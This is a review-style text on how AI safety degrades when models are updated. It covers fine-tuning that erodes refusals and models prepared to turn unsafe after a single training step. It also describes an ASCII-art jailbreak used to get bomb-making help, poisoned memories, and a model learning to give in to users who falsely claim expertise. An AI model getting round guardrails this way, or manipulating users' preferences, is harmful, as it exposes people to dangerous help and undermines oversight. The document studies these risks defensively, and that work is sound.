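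Researchers traced the fine-tuned model's failure to refuse to the last layers of the network. In a LLaMA model with extra safety training, the internal signal for refusing survived fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the first word of the answer, restored 97% of the lost preference for refusing. Only ten safety examples then brought the attack success rate back to 0%. That figure alone doesn't prove the repair was good, because a model that refused every request would also score 0%.

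The fine-tuning method also makes a large difference. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. With LoRA, attacks on LLaMA succeeded only 2% of the time after training on 100 harmless examples, but 45% of the time after 5,000.

Other experiments found less damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to train four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as before training, and only the 1B model had become more harmful on average.

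They also found that some apparent losses of safety were measurement errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. This error is unlikely to explain Guo and colleagues' results, because their training data contained free-text answers.

### Which training examples do the damage

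A filter for harmful content can't find these examples, since their content is harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked instead at each example's gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the weights. They sorted 15,000 ordinary instructions by gradient size and trained models on different groups of 3,000. The table shows the resulting attack success rates.

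| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Examples with large gradients often had very short answers, where the aligned model would have written a longer reply. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples push a model back towards its behaviour before alignment, which it learned from far more data than it saw during alignment. Models trained on these examples ended up closer to the original pretrained model, consistent with this explanation. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

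Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, argue that the direction of a change in a model's weights matters more than its size. They score each training example by whether it would move the weights more towards those of a model trained on harmful answers or those of a model trained on safe ones. They ranked a dataset of harmless instructions by this score, took five groups of 1,000, and trained Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. Scores calculated on this model also worked for the larger Qwen3-32B, where the rate fell from 29% for the riskiest group to 2% for the safest.

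When the size of the gradient affected the score, short answers tended to look risky whether or not they were, and the ranking became unreliable. Earlier gradient-based rankings also did badly in the same tests. With one of them, the rate was 3% in the group ranked riskiest and 16% in the group ranked safest. Gradient size may therefore be a less dependable guide than Bach and colleagues' results suggest.

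Selecting fine-tuning examples for safety may also offer little protection against harsher training. Guo and colleagues used two published methods, each to pick the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After full fine-tuning on these examples, attacks on LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded 53% and 67% of the time, compared with 76% for random examples. For a version of the model with extensive extra safety training, one method did worse than random selection, with an attack success rate of 71% compared with 63% for random examples.

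### What a test before an update can't show

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing a model's answers, however thoroughly, can't guarantee that the model will stay safe after even a small update on harmless data. Under mild technical conditions, for any set of forbidden answers and any update data, a model can exist that gives no forbidden answer now but gives one after a single training step. Even unlimited questioning can't distinguish it from a model that would stay safe.

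This is possible because different weights can produce the same answers but respond differently to training. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by a and then by b. A version in which a and b are both 1 returns every input unchanged, and so does a version in which a is 10 and b is 0.1, so no test of their answers before an update could tell them apart. If both versions are then trained for one step towards an output of 1.1 for an input of 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the first version's output moves to 1.002 and the second's to 1.1.

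The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that they are common. To test the idea on language models, Bakman and colleagues prepared versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B that would stop responding safely after an update. Before the update, each version responded safely to about 95% of the harmful requests in one test set. After one training step on 32 harmless instructions, the rate fell to 9% for Llama and 4% for Mistral. With the unprepared models, the same step left Llama's rate at 97% and lowered Mistral's from 85% to 81%.

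The prepared models mostly stayed safe when the update used mathematics problems instead. Unlike the models in the theorem, they didn't match the originals' answers exactly, so a broader test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility, and they leave open how often milder forms arise.

The proof covers only tests based on a model's answers. A developer who has the weights can apply a planned update to a copy and test that copy before release. But a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't do this in advance for every dataset they might use.

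### Safety classifiers and new model versions

Some services use a separate classifier to flag toxic or dangerous text. The classifier may take the main model's embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that represent each text inside the model. An update to the main model changes those numbers, so the classifier can fail even though it is unchanged.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They simulated model updates by adding noise to the embeddings. The classifiers' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 at the start. It fell by less than 5% with noise below 0.01, but with noise above 0.02 it was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

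Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as 2% of an embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. Both figures seem far too low for their main type of noise. Their formula adds noise separately to each number in the embedding, and one of their models produces embeddings with 896 numbers. The total noise would then be about 0.6 times the embedding's length (0.02 × √896), enough to turn it by about 31 degrees. Since they didn't compare real model versions, the experiment doesn't show whether a typical update changes embeddings that much.

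The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 as their performance dropped to chance, so an operator who monitored only that average could easily miss the failure. The classifiers made 72% of their mistakes with confidence above 80%. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update and checking it on newly labelled examples, which takes few resources for classifiers as simple as theirs.

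### Penalties for departing from earlier behaviour

Developers can also build protection into the update itself. A survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Static Models*, gives a general objective for updating an aligned model repeatedly. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_pref(θ) + λR(π_θ, π_old) − γM_old.

- **L_pref(θ)** is the loss on current preferences, where θ stands for the model's weights. It is low when the model gives the answers that people now want.
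- **R(π_θ, π_old)** measures how far the updated model's behaviour, π_θ, departs from that of earlier versions, π_old. A larger λ makes departures more costly.
- **M_old** is an optional reward for retaining or retrieving stored examples of earlier preferences, and γ sets its weight.

R is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time. The divergence is 0.14 if the new model refuses it 90% of the time, and 1.61 if it refuses half the time. With λ set to 1, the larger change would lower the total objective only if it reduced the rest of the objective by more than 1.61.

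*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) analyses how averaging this penalty over many prompts can hide serious failures. If refusals fall from 99% to 50% on one prompt in a hundred and stay the same on the rest, the average divergence is 0.016. If they fall from 99% to 97% on every prompt, the average divergence is 0.013. These penalties are nearly equal, but in the first case the model has lost about half its refusals on one kind of request.

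Bach and colleagues compared several protective methods while training models in four stages: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. O-LoRA keeps the changes for each new task separate from those for earlier tasks. The table shows average attack success rates over the stages.

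| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The KL penalty barely helped, and EWC made a large difference for only one model. On a second set of attacks on LLaMA, EWC did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. O-LoRA worked better but lowered Qwen2.5's average accuracy on the new tasks from 59% to 56%. Selecting examples kept accuracy about the same or improved it, but required 51% more computation. Rates varied widely between stages, so small differences in the table mean little. None of these models had more than 8 billion weights.

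A penalty for change also preserves old mistakes. If a developer decides that a chatbot should start answering medical questions it used to refuse, R counts the correction as a departure, just as it would if the chatbot lost a refusal it should have kept. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting an earlier rule from a conflict between old and new rules, and find that most current methods address only forgetting.

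### Updates with a certified bound

A penalty discourages harmful changes but doesn't rule them out. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set a strict limit. Let φ measure bad performance on a case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let M(θ, D′) be the change that an update method makes to the weights θ using new data D′. The method is δ-safe if, for every possible D′,

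E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where the average is over cases from the original task. If δ is 0.1, for example, no update can raise the average error on that task above 10%.

The method finds a range for each weight such that any combination of weights within the ranges meets the limit. A technique called interval bound propagation carries the ranges through the network to calculate the worst result they could produce. After any update, the method moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value. If a weight's range is 0.42 to 0.55 and training moves it to 0.60, the method resets it to 0.55. The guarantee holds for any new data or training method. The method also avoids the limitation that Bakman and colleagues proved, because it examines the model's weights as well as its answers.

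The calculation uses a finite sample, so it needs a safety margin. Certifying an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence requires a calculated worst-case error of no more than about 6.1% on 1,000 separate test cases, or 8.8% on 10,000.

So far the method has worked only on small networks or small parts of larger ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a small network for handwritten digits, the last layer of an image classifier, and simple classifiers that detected hate speech or sentiment from language models' fixed embeddings, but they didn't certify updates to a whole language model. The bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, so the allowed ranges for early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. The guarantee also covers only the chosen measure on the original kind of cases. A certified limit on errors in hate-speech detection wouldn't prevent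 sycophancy or protect performance on a new kind of request.

### Full retesting

Retesting the whole model after each update works for models of any size, because it needs only the model's answers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that retesting can be too expensive or too slow, or require data that the developer can no longer get. The results also depend on the tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that changing the set of harmful questions or the automatic judge could change the conclusions about the same fine-tuned models.

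After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. These steps address the failure OpenAI had just seen, but tests can still miss problems that nobody has thought to measure.

Rare problems are hard to find even with the right test. If an update causes a serious failure in one conversation in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. Even if each had only one conversation a week, that failure would have occurred about 500,000 times a week.

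Developers need a quick way to undo an update. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, which removed much of the harmful effect. The next day it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

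## What a frozen aligned model gets wrong, and what can adapt around it

A developer might prefer to test a model once and then leave its weights alone, since updates can weaken refusals or make the model flatter its users. But as the world changes, some of the model's answers will become wrong, even if its values were right at release.

### The case for continual learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Their argument applies when the world is too complex to master before release and a reward signal is still available afterwards. They identify four sources of change:

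- **The system's own actions.** A recommender changes what its users like.
- **Outside events.** Demand for taxis varies with the season, and robots' joints wear out.
- **New goals.** Owners or regulators change what they want from the system.
- **Novelty.** Situations arise that training didn't include, some of them rare and disastrous.

One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a version, collect users' reactions and train the next one in cycles of about two hours. This cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but had fewer to dismiss. At Lyft, a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with riders added over $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft tested it by alternating between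 policies in live use before releasing it everywhere.

Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly. They reply that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative", since they either degrade or need human intervention, which has its own risks. That is a good reason not to leave a system unattended for years, but it doesn't show that a system that changes itself is safer. Developers also rely on human intervention to test an update before release.

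The argument also depends on a reward that the developer can trust, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a programmer keeps a suggestion is a fairly good measure of its quality. Refusals have no equivalent measure, because a fraudster who was rightly refused and a nurse who was wrongly refused may both give a thumbs-down. The argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot's decisions about harmful requests.

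### The case for a fixed model

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, presents the opposite case. If the weights are fixed, a safety institute tests the same model that people will use, and its results hold until the next version. Researchers can compare versions, and a developer can restore the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the model learns from its users, they are no longer using the model that was tested.

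Oxford AIGI gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses some requests about security flaws. Some users object that they are security professionals. Suppose 95 out of 100 are telling the truth. A model rewarded for satisfying users will learn to give in when they object, so it will also help the five who are lying. Constant retesting may not solve this, because a model that also learns from the tests could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

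Errors in weights are also harder to repair. An operator can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but Oxford AIGI points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A developer can restore a saved copy of the model, but this discards everything useful the model has learned since.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making updates fully reversible. The paper describes "loss of certification" as the main drawback of continual learning, because test reports and approvals refer to one exact set of weights. Many released models round each weight to one of 16 levels, so each level covers a range of values. The method changes weights only within those ranges, and subtracting the update restores the release exactly. Published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83% to 99% of a set of new facts this way.

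The updated model still behaves differently from the original, and the researchers don't claim that tests of the original apply to it. In one sequence of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. Exact rollback limits how long a bad update lasts, but the developer still has to test each update.

Fixing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same either. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish adaptation within a conversation, adaptation through stored memories or documents, and changes to weights. All three can alter a model's answer to the same question. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that a poisoned memory can carry errors from one session to the next, and that repeated changes to stored information can change what a model refuses to do after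 it has passed its safety tests. It recommends saving versions of both memories and weights, with a separate way to roll back each.

Most current language models have fixed weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. Memory features are already common, so operators have to deal with changing behaviour even if they never update a deployed model's weights.

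### What NIST's proof shows

*Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, a June 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (one written to make a model break its rules). This mathematical result seems to favour constant updating.

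The underlying paper is by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement

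"every program that outputs x is longer than n."

The proof then has four steps:

1. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many prompts.
2. Write a program that searches through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
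3. This program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For a large n, the program is much shorter than n.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n would output x, which contradicts T. So the checker never accepts a proof of T, even for prompts where T is true.

This version assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A second version covers models with a maximum prompt length and assumes that the system has every program that can output a prompt of that length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output all the blocked prompts, so T is false and the checker correctly does not accept it.

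The theorem doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. T is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and x is a prompt that the policy already blocks. A filter that refuses every prompt can't be jailbroken, yet the theorem applies to it too. To prove that every useful system has a weakness, Vassilev would need a further premise about which prompts the system must answer.

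The practical evidence for NIST's advice is stronger than the proof. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. To make attacks too expensive, rather than impossible, NIST recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, that developers keep updating guardrails against them, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly.

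None of this requires new weights. Vassilev's list of guardrails includes input filters, safety classifiers, output checks and human approval of actions, as well as alignment training. The theorem would apply equally to a retrained model, so it gives no reason to prefer retraining to adding a filter.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which adds safety guidance and input and output checks around an unchanged model. The system learns from failures, but only through seven permitted types of update. Each update is subject to hard limits, and one filter rejects text that would weaken safety. The system saves a version with each update, so an operator can restore any earlier set of rules exactly.

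### Four things that can go out of date

The right remedy depends on what has gone out of date.

| What is out of date | Example | Lightest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A medicine has a new maximum dose | Retrieve the current document |
| A frequency | Fraudsters start making a request that was nearly always innocent | Change an instruction or a threshold |
| The link between a request and its consequences | Attackers find a use for a task that used to be harmless | Add an instruction or filter, and retrain if the model can't recognise the new use |
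| The values applied | A developer decides to give adults franker advice about drug use | Revise the written specification, and retrain if the model doesn't follow it |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways to update Qwen3-8B on facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. It also tested the model on facts that hadn't changed, to check for side effects. GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a model's prompt, did best on the changed facts, but its F1 score was only 0.24 out of 1. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, cut the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15.

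None of the eight methods was ordinary retrieval, in which the system looks up the current article when someone asks, so the results don't count against retrieval, the lightest remedy. They do suggest that an operator shouldn't keep adding facts to a general prompt without checking the system's other answers. Written notes worked better for skills. A growing set of notes raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step email tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights.

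Some changes may be too gradual or faint to describe in a prompt. In the same study, the models predicted whether a company's share price would rise after its annual report. Both prompt-rewriting methods got worse on later years, while SDFT improved to about 62%. The later averages cover few years, so this is weak evidence that models need training to pick up such changes.

**Frequencies.** A frozen model can misjudge how common a kind of request has become, though the evidence for this is indirect. It usually sees one conversation at a time, so it can't tell that thousands of other people have just sent the same request. NIST notes that once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another soon afterwards. A kind of request can therefore become much more suspicious within days, long before a developer could train a new model.

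Vassilev describes a 2024 attack that hid part of a forbidden request in a picture made of keyboard characters and asked the model to decode it. Decoding such pictures had been a harmless task. The attack used it to get past guardrails on bomb-making, so those guardrails didn't cover what the task could now lead to. A filter that decodes the picture before checking the request might be enough to stop the attack.

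**Values.** A model can have the right priorities but apply them too strictly or too leniently. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared models' moral judgements in different languages. The models ranked moral priorities similarly across languages (an average correlation of 0.88) but judged more leniently in Chinese. This resembles a risk score with good discrimination but poor calibration, and the paper argues that adjusting a severity threshold is easier than retraining a model's values. Because the paper compared languages rather than dates, its results aren't evidence that the models' values were out of date.

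### A tenfold rise in malicious requests

Suppose people ask a chatbot to write an email in which a bank asks a customer to confirm their account details. Companies use such emails to train staff to recognise fraud, and fraudsters use them to steal. At first, 1% of these requests are malicious, but the share rises to 10% after a criminal group starts using the chatbot.

The developer values a full answer to an honest user at +1 and a full answer to a fraudster at −20. A limited answer, which explains the warning signs and gives a short sample marked as an exercise, is worth +0.7 for an honest user and −2 for a fraudster. A refusal is worth 0. If p is the probability that the request is malicious, the expected values are

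full answer: (1 − p) − 20p

limited answer: 0.7(1 − p) − 2p.

When p is 1%, the full answer is worth 0.79 and the limited one 0.67. When p is 10%, the full answer is worth −1.10 and the limited one 0.43, so the best response changes from the full answer to the limited one even though the developer's values stay the same. The full answer is best when p is below 1.6%, the limited answer between 1.6% and 26%, and refusal above that.

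If honest and malicious users each write the same kinds of request as before, the rise is label shift. The odds of malice then rise elevenfold for every request, but the probability of malice rises more for some requests than for others.

| Request | Risk before | Best response | Risk now | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a staff training course | 0.1% | Full | 1.1% | Full |
| Gives no context | 1% | Full | 10% | Limited |
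| Asks how to avoid spam filters | 5% | Limited | 37% | Refuse |

A frozen model that keeps giving full answers to requests without context now acts against the values it learned. The operator can fix this by instructing it to give limited answers unless the user explains the purpose, and can remove the instruction when the fraud stops. Retraining would fit the weights to a temporary rate of fraud and could weaken other refusals.

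To measure the rise, the operator could investigate a random sample of 200 of these requests. About two would be malicious before the change and 20 after it. But investigators often can't tell a user's intent from the text alone, so they would also need evidence such as fraud reports or other activity on the same account.

The correction fails if the fraudsters adapt. In the table, describing a training course is about ten times as common among honest users as among fraudsters. If fraudsters start mentioning such courses as often as honest users do, the description no longer distinguishes the two groups, and the risk for those requests rises from 1.1% to 10%. The operator would then need other evidence of who is asking.

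### Preferences that change and systems that change them

So far the developer's values have stayed the same, but people's values change too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when those preferences change. They write the reward for an action as R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions can change θ.

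In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but if exposed, he will come to believe them and want more. One possible objective scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, adding up R_θₜ over all steps t. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so three exposures total +100. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

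Behdin and colleagues treat a recommender's effect on its users as a reason to keep learning. Bob's case shows the danger, because the system may have created the new preferences it learns from. Looking only one step ahead doesn't always help. For example, misleading headlines win clicks immediately, while the loss of users' trust shows only over a longer period.

The opposite choice is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, R_θ₀. This protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system does best by keeping him one and changing his mind back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because he may sincerely ask for more of the same.

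A frozen language model carries a milder version of this risk. It will keep applying the standards of its training data, even if it does not act to stop people from changing their minds. Replacing it every year limits how long those standards stay out of date, although the people who rate the next version may have formed some of their views while using the last one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious. One uses the preferences people would have had without the system. This allows for natural changes of mind, but nobody can observe those preferences directly, and it rules out improvements the system could have helped people make. Another, ParetoUD, allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing.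 Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

Following people's latest preferences also requires telling a real change of mind from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person made 60 choices per session, some of them repeated, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

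Much of this could happen without any change in values. If someone chooses patient A 85% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 26%). A system that retrained on each new answer would partly be fitting random variation.

There were also signs of real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). For the least consistent participants, models trained on one session made more errors on later choices in three of four tests. This group's error rates were also 5 to 16 percentage points higher than the most consistent group's, partly because inconsistent answers are by definition harder to predict.

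Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier choices are a better guide. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well. The study covered only days and used members of the public, so it is weak evidence of how moral views change over the years a model might stay in use.

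Asking people for their reasons also gives a developer a better basis for revising a written specification than counting approving clicks. If people say they now want franker medical advice because they can't get a doctor's appointment, the developer can check whether appointments are hard to get, and critics can dispute the proposed revision before anyone trains a model on it. But people can also repeat reasons they learned from the system, so the developer should include some people who don't use it.
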